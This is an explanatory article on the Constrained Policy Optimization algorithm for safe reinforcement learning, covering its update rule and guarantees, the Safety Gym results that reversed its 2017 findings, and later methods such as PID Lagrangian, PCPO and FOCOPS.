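# Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel, 2017) and its influence on safe reinforcement learning

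## How Constrained Policy Optimization works and what its proof guarantees

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. CPO tries to increase the reward while keeping a second quantity, a cost that represents harm, under a fixed limit. Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel presented the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. They described it as the first general-purpose policy search method to guarantee that the agent nearly meets its limits at every iteration of training. The guarantee rests on a theorem about an idealized version of the update, and at realistic settings the theorem's bound on how far the agent can exceed a limit is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

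All four authors gave UC Berkeley as their affiliation, and Abbeel also gave OpenAI. There is little record of who did what. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), restates the work as a chapter, and in the acknowledgements he thanks Held and Tamar for their "guidance throughout the CPO project". Tamar's Technion page, *Aviv Tamar*, lists an earlier postdoc with Abbeel at Berkeley. These sources suggest that Tamar had an advising role, but they don't show whether any particular part of the theory is his. The 2017 paper credits Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent bound at about the same time.

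### Reward under a cost limit

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the current state and outputs probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to increase the expected discounted total reward $J(\pi)$, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The agent learns by trying actions, so it will try some harmful ones. Achiam and colleagues give the example of a factory robot arm that could damage itself or hurt people nearby while it learns to assemble a new product.

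One way to make an agent safer is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Achiam objects that nobody can check before training which penalty weight will give the level of safety they want. If the weight is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Achiam also objects that a weight that produces a safe policy at the end of training doesn't ensure that the policies along the way are safe.

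A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) states the limit directly. It is an ordinary decision problem (states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward) plus one or more cost functions, each with its own cost limit $d$. With a single cost, the task is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total cost of running the policy. For a finite problem with known dynamics, linear programming finds the optimal policy. That route is closed for a robot with a neural network policy and dynamics that nobody has written down.

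The usual approach in such cases is a Lagrangian method. It trains on reward minus $\nu$ times cost and adjusts the weight $\nu$, the multiplier, as training goes on:

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier grows while the cost is over the limit and shrinks while the cost is under it, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast it changes. The final policy may well meet the limit, but there is no guarantee that the policies before it do.

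CPO instead builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm without cost constraints that Abbeel also co-wrote. Data from the old policy become unreliable for judging a new policy that differs a lot from it, and a single bad update can ruin a neural network policy. TRPO therefore searches for the best new policy only inside a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one (a measure of how much the action probabilities differ) is at most $\delta$. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes CPO as TRPO with its trust region intersected with the set of safe policies.

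### One update, step by step

The current policy $\pi_k$ first runs for a while and produces a batch of data. From the batch the program estimates advantages: $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is in state $s$ than the policy's average action there, and $A_C(s,a)$ is how much costlier. These give a surrogate for the cost of any candidate policy $\pi$:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\, a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

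The subscript $s\sim d^{\pi_k}$ means that the states are sampled from those the old policy visits. The surrogate is the cost the new policy would have if it chose its own actions but kept arriving in the old policy's states. It is accurate for small changes because its value and gradient are correct at $\pi_k$. CPO's update picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is at most $d$ and whose average KL divergence from $\pi_k$ is at most $\delta$.

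With thousands of parameters even this problem is too expensive to solve directly, so the program simplifies it again. Write $x$ for the change in parameters, $g$ for the gradient of the reward, $b$ for the gradient of the cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit (negative if there is slack). Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The problem becomes

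$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

Reward and cost are now linear, and the trust region is an ellipsoid. The solution has the form

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b),$$

with one multiplier $\lambda$ for the trust region and another, $\nu$, for the cost. If the cost limit does not bind, $\nu$ is zero and the step is TRPO's. For a single cost Achiam and colleagues derive a formula for both multipliers. For $m$ costs the program solves a small problem in $m+1$ variables, which is still far easier than a search over the whole network.

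Because the linear approximation is inexact, the proposed step may overshoot. A line search shrinks the step until the estimated surrogate cost and KL divergence are within their limits. This check reuses the batch already collected, so the agent adopts the new policy without first trying it in the environment.

Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region brings the linearized cost back under it. CPO then drops reward from consideration and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region permits:

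$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

The same line search follows.

A two-parameter example illustrates this. Let $H$ be the identity matrix, $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$ and $\delta=0.02$, and let the current policy have a slack of 0.05, so $c=-0.05$. Increasing either parameter raises reward, but only increasing the first raises cost. The trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\cdot 0.02}=0.2$. TRPO would follow $g$ to the edge of the circle at (0.141, 0.141), raising the cost by 0.141, which exceeds the slack of 0.05. CPO increases the first parameter only until the slack is used up and increases the second as far as the trust region allows, reaching (0.05, 0.194). The predicted gain in reward falls from 0.283 to 0.244, and the cost multiplier is $\nu\approx 0.74$.

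If the policy instead starts 0.1 over the limit, CPO can still fix this in one ordinary update. The step (-0.1, 0.173) removes the excess and also increases reward. If the policy starts 0.3 over, no step within the circle can remove the excess, because the circle's radius is only 0.2. The recovery rule then gives (-0.2, 0), which leaves the cost 0.1 too high and lowers predicted reward by 0.2.

In the first case, a Lagrangian method may well start with a multiplier of zero if the cost has so far stayed under the limit, because it carries the multiplier over from earlier updates. It then takes the plain step to (0.141, 0.141) and exceeds the limit by 0.091. The multiplier changes only after that step. With a learning rate of 0.01 (the better of the two that Achiam and colleagues tried for their Lagrangian baseline), it rises by about 0.0009, whereas CPO used a multiplier of 0.74. CPO recalculates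 its multiplier in every update, so it has no lag and no multiplier learning rate to tune. The advantage of a carried-over multiplier is that it keeps growing for as long as the measured cost stays too high, whatever the reason. CPO doesn't accumulate persistent errors in this way and depends entirely on its local estimates being good.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" adds a safety margin, called cost shaping, to allow for errors in those estimates. The program constrains $C^+ = C + \Delta$ instead of the true cost $C$. Since $\Delta$ is never negative, a policy that keeps the total of $C^+ $ under $d$ also keeps the total of $C$ under $d$. In the experiments, the cost was usually 1 for each step in an unsafe state, and $\Delta$ came from a small second network that predicted the probability of entering such a state within the next 5 or 20 steps. $\Delta$ therefore also gives a warning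 before the harm occurs, while $C$ is still zero. The size of the margin has to be tuned. $\Delta$ had a weight of 1 in most of the tasks that used it and 0.01 in another.

### The bound and its size

The theory concerns how wrong the surrogate can be. An identity from earlier work by Sham Kakade and John Langford gives the exact difference in cost between an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$. It looks just like the surrogate's correction term, except that the states come from the new policy's visits. The surrogate's error is therefore at most the mismatch between the two sets of visits, multiplied by the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state,

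$$\epsilon = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C(s,a)]\big|,$$

with a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front. Achiam and colleagues then prove a lemma that bounds the mismatch by the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Together these steps give the policy performance bound, here in its version for costs:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \;+\; \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

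$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, and the trust region limits $D_{KL}$. Intuitively, $1-\gamma$ is squared in the second term because small changes in behavior compound over a long horizon into different states, and the costs of being in those states also add up over that horizon.

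One could build an algorithm directly on this inequality by charging every candidate policy for its divergence from the old one. Starting from a policy within the limit, such an algorithm would never lower the reward and never break the limit. Its steps would be tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the charge on the square root of the KL divergence is about $14{,}000\,\epsilon$, so a policy with a slack of 5 and $\epsilon=1$ could move by a KL divergence of roughly 0.0000001 per update, unless its surrogate cost happened to fall. TRPO-style steps are on the order of 0.01. The authors therefore replaced the charge with a plain trust region and accepted a weaker guarantee, their Proposition 2:

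$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the numerator is $0.1414 \times 0.99\,\epsilon \approx 0.14\,\epsilon$ and the denominator is 0.0001, so the worst-case violation is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ for any policy. The bound therefore guarantees nothing if the new policy's actions raise expected future cost by about 0.07 in even one state. The paper's experiments used $\gamma=0.995$, which gives a worst-case violation of about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$, compared with cost limits between 0.1 and 10.

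So we cannot use Proposition 2 to certify that a given training run is safe, but I think it is still useful in other ways.

The bound shows that the surrogate's error vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks, and it gives the rate at which the worst-case error grows with the horizon. It also closed a gap in the theory of TRPO. Earlier bounds depended on the largest divergence in any state, which nobody can measure from samples, while TRPO in practice limits the average divergence. The new bound uses the average and gives plain TRPO a worst-case guarantee on lost reward of the same form as CPO's.

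Other researchers have reused the inequality for their own algorithms. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a training step that ignores the cost constraint, and its proof uses CPO's corollaries to bound how much the cost can rise during that step. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to a different kind of constraint and note that their bound, like CPO's, loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match.

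### From the theorem to the program

Proposition 2 applies to the exact solution of the trust-region problem, with exact advantages. The program solves an approximation that linearizes the reward and cost and replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic. This introduces little error for small steps but more for large ones. Because $H$ has as many rows as the network has parameters, the program never inverts it and instead approximates the products $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the iterative conjugate gradient method. The line search catches some of the resulting errors, but only those visible in the batch's estimates.

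Sampling error is probably the most serious of the gaps, because it also affects the line search. Tangri and Calliess point out that CPO's bounds leave out any error from estimating advantages and expected costs. Tamar, who co-wrote the CPO paper, studied a closely related problem with Sarafian and Kraus in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They show that the standard error of an action's estimated value grows as the action gets rarer, in proportion to one over the square root of its probability. Other things equal, the standard error for an action that the old policy takes 1% of the time is ten times that for one it always takes. They conclude that TRPO and PPO (a simpler successor to TRPO) do not guarantee improvement when they learn from finite data. Their argument concerns reward, but it should also apply to cost, because CPO estimates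 cost advantages from finite batches too.

This happened in the 2017 paper's higher-dimensional tasks, where one setting of the cost-advantage estimator made the cost gradients much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps until Achiam et al. changed the setting. The two-parameter example suggests why. When the policy is 0.1 over the limit and the estimate of $b$ is twice its true size, CPO moves the first parameter by -0.05, which removes only half the excess, although according to the inflated estimate it removes all of it.

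The fully guaranteed algorithm also needs an initial policy that meets the limit, and a freshly initialized network may not. Proposition 2 applies only when the trust-region problem has a solution, so it does not cover recovery steps, and the paper does not bound how many such steps it takes to get back under the limit. The 2017 experiments and the later benchmark Safety Gym give conflicting evidence on how much these gaps matter in practice. Several later methods try to fix individual approximations.

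### A limit on the average

Even if the program matched the theorem exactly and the bound were tight, a policy that satisfies the constraint could still sometimes incur very high costs, because the CMDP limits only expected cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost of 10 meets a limit of 25, although the cost in one episode in ten is four times that limit. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same criticism, that many safe runs can offset rare catastrophes in the average. The criticism concerns the problem statement, so it applies equally to Lagrangian methods with an expected-cost limit.

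Achiam and his coauthors knew of the alternatives. In his thesis, Achiam lists a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some level and a limit on the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes (the conditional value at risk). In his talk *Generalization and Safety in Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Tamar describes an approach to safety that puts risk measures into the training objective.

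CPO's techniques can also handle such limits. Tangri and Calliess want the probability of exceeding the limit to stay below a chosen threshold, and they use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability using only the mean and variance of the total cost. Both quantities have surrogates of the kind CPO uses, once the state includes a running total of the cost so far. The method is conservative, however. The policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred has a mean cost of 10 and a variance of 900, so for a limit of 25 the inequality gives a probability of at most $900/(900+15^2)=0.8$, when the true probability is 0.1. The method would therefore reject this policy even if the designer accepted one bad episode in ten.

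## The 2017 experiments and their reversal in Safety Gym

In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept close to its cost limits, while a Lagrangian method often overshot them. Two years later, Achiam and two colleagues at OpenAI compared the same kinds of algorithm on Safety Gym, a larger and harder set of tasks. This time the Lagrangian methods held the limit, and CPO exceeded it almost everywhere. The reversal is well supported, but its cause is less clear, because the 2019 paper contains no experiments that separate the possible explanations.

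### The 2017 tasks and results

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks in a physics simulator. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running along a large circle:

$$R=\frac{v^\top(-y,\,x)}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-r\big|}.$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the robot's position, $v$ its velocity and $r$ the radius of the circle. The numerator is largest for fast counterclockwise motion, and the denominator grows as the robot moves away from the circle. The robot also incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip down the middle. For one of the robots, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 to either side of the center, which puts about four fifths of the circle off limits. There are no walls, so the robot can only learn where the strip's edges are from the cost. The best permitted path goes up one edge of the strip and down the other.

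In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. The cost limit for the simplest robot was 0.1, or about one bomb in ten episodes.

The experiments used three simulated robots: a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. Achiam and colleagues trained every combination of robot and task except the humanoid on Gather, which made five environments with one constraint each. They averaged results over 5 random seeds (separate training runs that differ only in their random numbers) for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

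"Constrained Policy Optimization" mainly compared CPO with a Lagrangian method it called primal-dual optimization (PDO). PDO used the same trust region, line search and network as CPO. The only difference was that PDO carried its multiplier over from one update to the next, starting at zero, while CPO recalculated it at each update. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of recalculating the multiplier.

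In the 2017 experiments, CPO tracked the cost limit almost exactly in both point-mass environments and approximately in the rest. Primal-dual optimization (PDO) usually ended training within the limit but exceeded it along the way. On Circle with the ant, PDO's cost was acceptable until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. Achiam et al. suggest that a new skill can raise the penalty the agent needs faster than PDO's multiplier can increase. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the point-mass environments kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward, and it doesn't protect against a skill learned after the multiplier has fallen.

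The other comparison was between CPO, which needs no penalty weight, and TRPO trained on reward minus a fixed penalty, with weights of 1, 5 and 50. On the Circle task with the ant, agents trained with a weight of 1 ran well but accumulated very high costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

The comparison with PDO is weakened because the learning curves, except those for Gather with the point mass, show the shaped cost $C^+$, which includes the safety margin, rather than the true cost $C$. The limit on $C^+$ is stricter, so this doesn't make CPO look safer than it was. But a spike in $C^+$ may not violate the true limit, so these curves don't show how often PDO violated it.

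A separate test measured the true cost for CPO with and without shaping. Shaping almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors, and CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it.

### OpenAI's case for constraints

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of avoiding harm while an agent learns by trial and error. They did not advocate a specific algorithm, but argued that designers should specify safety separately from task performance. They considered constraints the natural way to do so because engineers in other fields already state safety requirements as conditions a system must meet. They also argued that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing hazards further no longer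 makes the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit expresses that point directly, whereas a weighted sum of objectives has no standard way to express it.

OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. This almost literally describes a Lagrangian method, but it also fits CPO, which sets a new fine for every update.

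Ray and colleagues also answer an objection from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. Hand-written reward functions are often wrong, and hand-written cost functions may be too, so constraints might only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that costs, like rewards, can be learned from human judgments. They conjecture that learned costs would transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This seems plausible for a rule that general, but their experiments don't test it, because every cost in Safety Gym is hand-written.

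### What Safety Gym measures

Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments combine three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo, which has twelve controls), three tasks (reach a goal, press the right button, push a box to a goal) and two levels of clutter. Depending on the environment, the clutter includes hazardous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator randomizes the layout before every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route as it could in Circle.

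Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, however many objects the robot touches. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a robot could be unsafe for up to 2.5% of steps on average. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. They ran CPO, PPO and TRPO without constraints, and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

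They report three scores, each relative to what unconstrained PPO reached in the same environment. The return score is the agent's final reward divided by PPO's. The cost rate score does the same for the average cost per step over the whole of training. The violation score compares only the excess over the limit:

$$\bar M = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{\max(10^{-6},\; J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d)}.$$

For example, if the cost limit is 25 and PPO ends with a cost of 75, an agent that ends with a cost of 55 has a violation score of 0.6. Even a good method is unlikely to score exactly zero, because noise that pushes its cost above the limit raises the score, and noise that pushes it below the limit doesn't offset this.

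| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but it doesn't win because it broke the cost limit. Its excess over the limit was on average 59% of PPO's, far too much to attribute to noise. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, and compare return and cost rate only among agents that meet it. This rule makes sense because unsafe shortcuts earn reward in these environments. If return alone counted, the best algorithm in the table would be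 TRPO, which ignores cost entirely.

On Doggo, however, both Lagrangian methods kept to the limit but earned almost no reward. Under the rule, a robot that stood still in a safe spot would rank just as well as PPO-Lagrangian. CPO did earn reward, but its violations were slightly worse than those of PPO, which had no constraint. None of the three constrained algorithms learned to walk both usefully and safely, although PPO and TRPO learned to walk easily.

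OpenAI's announcement described the finding as "overturning a previous result in the field". Achiam was first author of the earlier paper and a co-author of the new one.

The two papers contradict each other less than this suggests, at least about Lagrangian methods. Achiam and colleagues objected in 2017 that PDO's cost spiked during training, though they granted that it usually converged to an acceptable policy. Safety Gym's violation score covers only the end of training. Its cost rate averages over the whole run, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. The Lagrangian methods could therefore still have had the flaw that Achiam and colleagues saw in them, but CPO's own record of staying within the limit did change.

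### Why CPO did worse

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the 2017 environments. In his thesis, Achiam surmises from the results that CPO kept its surrogate cost within the limit while the true cost exceeded it. If so, the fault lies in the cost estimate rather than in the part of the program that solves for the update.

Such an error could persist if, for example, every update left the true cost 10 higher than the surrogate predicted. With a limit of 25, the cost under CPO would settle at 35, because each update predicted to remove the excess of 10 would leave the true cost unchanged. Every surrogate check would still succeed. A Lagrangian method with the same error would keep raising its multiplier until the measured cost fell to 25. This would explain why the Lagrangian methods coped "despite approximation errors", in the words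 of the 2019 paper.

The diagnosis leaves open what caused the error. The batches may have been too small, the networks that estimate cost advantages may have been biased, or the new policy may have visited states that the old one rarely saw. More data per update should help with small batches, and a smaller trust region should help with unfamiliar states, but Ray and colleagues do not report testing either change.

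The Safety Gym scores also don't settle whether CPO fails more as tasks get harder. CPO's average violation score was 0.757 on the less cluttered level and 0.428 on the more cluttered one. But the score is relative to PPO's costs, which are much higher on the more cluttered level, so the lower score may still represent a larger violation. The differences between robots fit the hypothesis better, since CPO scored about 0.35 on Point and 0.36 on Car but 1.065 on Doggo.

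Another strong candidate explanation is that Ray and colleagues ran CPO without the safety margin that cost shaping provides. A margin of 10 would have removed the violation in the case above. CPO nearly met its limits without shaping in the 2017 test, which counts against this explanation, but its errors on those tasks were apparently small. The 2019 paper includes no run of CPO with shaping. The comparison was even-handed, since the Lagrangian methods also ran without shaping, but they needed a margin less than CPO did.

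Tuning could also have affected the results. Ray and colleagues set the hyperparameters by hand for each class of algorithm and warn that the results don't show the best each class could do. CPO had already proved sensitive to its settings in 2017. Achiam writes in his thesis that reported differences between deep learning methods often come from subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. Neither paper tests how much of the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods would remain after a systematic hyperparameter search.

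The small number of seeds is a much weaker explanation. Three runs are too few to trust a close result in one environment, but each algorithm had 54 runs in total, and CPO's average violation was far higher than that of both Lagrangian methods for all three robots. Chance might have affected the size of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain why CPO did worse.

Another possible explanation is that the Lagrangian methods of 2019 were better than PDO. The faster of PDO's two learning rates had worked better, so an even faster one might have prevented the spikes. PPO-Lagrangian also uses a different policy update, although TRPO-Lagrangian, which is closer to PDO, held the limit just as well. A better baseline could explain why the Lagrangian methods improved, but not why CPO broke its limits.

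Running the 2019 code on the 2017 tasks would have helped separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of the new implementation. Safety Gym includes a version of Circle for debugging, but Ray and colleagues did not use it in the benchmark. Most likely, CPO's estimates were worse in Safety Gym and it no longer had a margin to absorb the errors, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

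### A faster multiplier

Achiam writes in his thesis that Safety Gym allowed the researchers "to find the limits of CPO" and inspired them "to press in a different direction". Instead of repairing CPO, he looked for a method that would be as robust across tasks as the Lagrangian methods and adapt as quickly as CPO, without CPO's approximation errors.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed the solution from control engineering. A PID controller holds a quantity at a target by reacting to the current error (the proportional part), the accumulated past error (the integral part) and the rate of change (the derivative part). They noticed that the ordinary multiplier update uses only the accumulated error, and added the other two terms. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the current excess, the rule is

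$$I_k=\max(0,\; I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),$$

$$\nu_k=\max\Big(0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\max\big(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

The three constants $K$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P=K_D=0$ this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

Suppose that $K_I=0.01$ and the cost is 20 over the limit for ten updates. The ordinary multiplier climbs slowly from 0.2 to 2. It is at its peak when the cost returns to the limit, so it pushes the cost well below the limit before shrinking. The agent gives up reward in the meantime, and the cost climbs back over the limit as the penalty fades. A proportional term with $K_P=0.05$ damps these swings. It adds 1 to the multiplier at the first update, vanishes as soon as the excess does, and turns negative when the cost is under the limit. The derivative term reacts while the cost is still rising, so it can act before a violation. The integral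 term is still needed to remove a persistent excess.

Stooke and colleagues built the rule into PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. The ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments, which supports the 2017 criticism. In a demanding Doggo task, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise while reward stayed high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agent received less reward. The proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of $K_I$ in all four environments where they compared settings in detail, which makes the method easier to tune. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in another Doggo task.

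They reported a new state of the art for Safety Gym. The original benchmark set the limit at 25, but their Doggo experiments loosened it to 50 in one task and to between 50 and 200 in another. So the results don't show that the new rule solves the Doggo tasks on which the Lagrangian methods had earned almost no reward.

Part of the idea also predates the 2020 paper. Stooke and colleagues believed they were the first to use a proportional-integral rule for a learned multiplier, but Achiam shows in his thesis that the quadratic penalty method, which dates from 1969, already gives such a rule when combined with the ordinary update. That combination does not include the derivative term.

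The 2020 paper mainly compares PID control with the ordinary Lagrangian method. Stooke and colleagues discuss CPO only as related work, objecting to its time-consuming line search and citing its results in Safety Gym. They did not run CPO themselves, so the argument that PID control beats it depends on the 2019 comparison.

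## Methods derived from CPO and the tests their inventors ran

Achiam moved from CPO to Lagrangian methods, but other researchers kept modifying CPO. Five methods published between 2020 and 2026 each keep part of CPO and replace something their inventors considered a fault, and a sixth changes what the constraint limits. The inventors of the first five all reported better results than CPO's. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because their papers report very different results for CPO itself, with its reward on one shared task differing by a factor of twelve between two papers.

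### A reward step, then a projection

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) addresses CPO's recovery step, which ignores reward whenever the policy is too far over its limit. Tsung-Yen Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split each update in two. The program first takes the plain TRPO step for reward, ignoring cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose linearized cost is within the limit. In the notation used for CPO, the combined step is

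$$x = s\,H^{-1}g - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s\,b^\top H^{-1}g + c}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b, \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}.$$

The matrix $L$ determines how distance is measured when finding the nearest point. Setting $L=H$ gives KL divergence, and setting $L$ to the identity matrix gives Euclidean distance between parameters. PCPO does not use CPO's line search.

In the two-parameter example, the TRPO step goes to (0.141, 0.141), but the slack allows only 0.05 in the first parameter. PCPO projects the step to (0.05, 0.141), changing only that parameter. CPO finds the best point that satisfies both limits, which is (0.05, 0.194). PCPO's predicted gain in reward is therefore 0.191, compared with 0.244 for CPO.

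The smaller step could still turn out better, because the predictions are only estimates. PCPO's step has a length of 0.15 and CPO's has a length of 0.2, so PCPO's errors from ignored curvature, which grow roughly with the square of the length, should be about 44% smaller. If the second parameter also raised cost, by 0.2 per unit, but this didn't show up in the batch, CPO would exceed the limit by 0.039 and PCPO by 0.028.

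However, CPO could get the same benefit from a smaller trust region. With the KL projection and a single cost, PCPO's step is always the one CPO would take with a trust region of some other size, because the two steps have the same form and satisfy the same optimality conditions. In the example, CPO with $\delta=0.01125$ also goes to (0.05, 0.141).

The two methods differ more when the policy is far over its limit. When the policy is 0.3 over, PCPO moves to (-0.3, 0.141), which removes the whole predicted excess. CPO's recovery step leaves an excess of 0.1 and loses slightly more reward. But PCPO's step is 0.33 long, which takes it well outside the trust region of radius 0.2, where the estimates are less reliable. Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues prove a bound for this case, which CPO's theory doesn't cover. Their bound replaces $\delta$ with $\delta + c^2/(2b^\top H^{-1}b)$. In this example,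 that raises the value from 0.02 to 0.065 and the worst-case error term by 80%. For a policy that starts within the limit, the bound is the same as CPO's.

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, PCPO, on Gather and Circle with the point mass and the ant, and on two traffic tasks, with five runs each. In one traffic task the agent controls traffic lights, and in the other it controls autonomous vehicles at a bottleneck. The paper reports over 3.5 times less constraint violation on average than existing methods and around 15% more reward. At equal reward, CPO accumulated 66 times as much violation as PCPO on Circle with the point mass, and 15 times as much on Gather.

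The experiments probably exaggerate this advantage because all the algorithms used $\delta=0.0001$, a hundredth of a typical TRPO value. This limits how far CPO can move in a recovery step, but it doesn't limit PCPO's projection. With this $\delta$ in the two-parameter example, CPO would need more than 20 updates to remove an excess of 0.3, while PCPO would still need only one. The experiments used no other $\delta$, so they don't show how much of PCPO's lead depends on it.

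### Replacing the second-order update

PCPO still relies on CPO's linear and quadratic approximations and on products with $H^{-1}$. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid them with a method called FOCOPS. They start from CPO's trust-region problem but let the policy assign any probabilities to actions, whether or not the network can represent them. The best policy then has a simple form:

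$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add to 1. Suppose the old policy chooses equally between two actions. The first has a reward advantage and a cost advantage of 1, and the second has -1 for both. With $\lambda=1.5$ and no cost penalty ($\nu=0$), the first action's probability rises to 79%. At $\nu=1$, reward and cost cancel and it stays at 50%. At $\nu=2$, it falls to 21%.

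The program then trains the network toward $\pi^*$ with ordinary gradient steps, leaving out states where the policy has already moved too far. CPO's bound on cost applies to $\pi^*$, which the network only approximates.

Calculating the multipliers exactly would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues fix $\lambda$ and adjust $\nu$ gradually by the Lagrangian rule. FOCOPS therefore lacks CPO's recalculated multiplier, the only feature that distinguished CPO from PDO in the 2017 experiments. In practice it is a Lagrangian method whose policy update comes from CPO's trust-region problem.

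The experiments covered six simulated robots with speed limits and two versions of Circle, with ten seeds each. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all eight tasks, including 1,830 against 1,406 on the speed-limited ant and 966 against 391 on Circle with the ant. But CPO's average cost was at or below the limit on every task, whereas FOCOPS slightly exceeded it on two. CPO's weakness here was low reward, whereas Ray and colleagues found in Safety Gym that its weakness was exceeding the cost limit.

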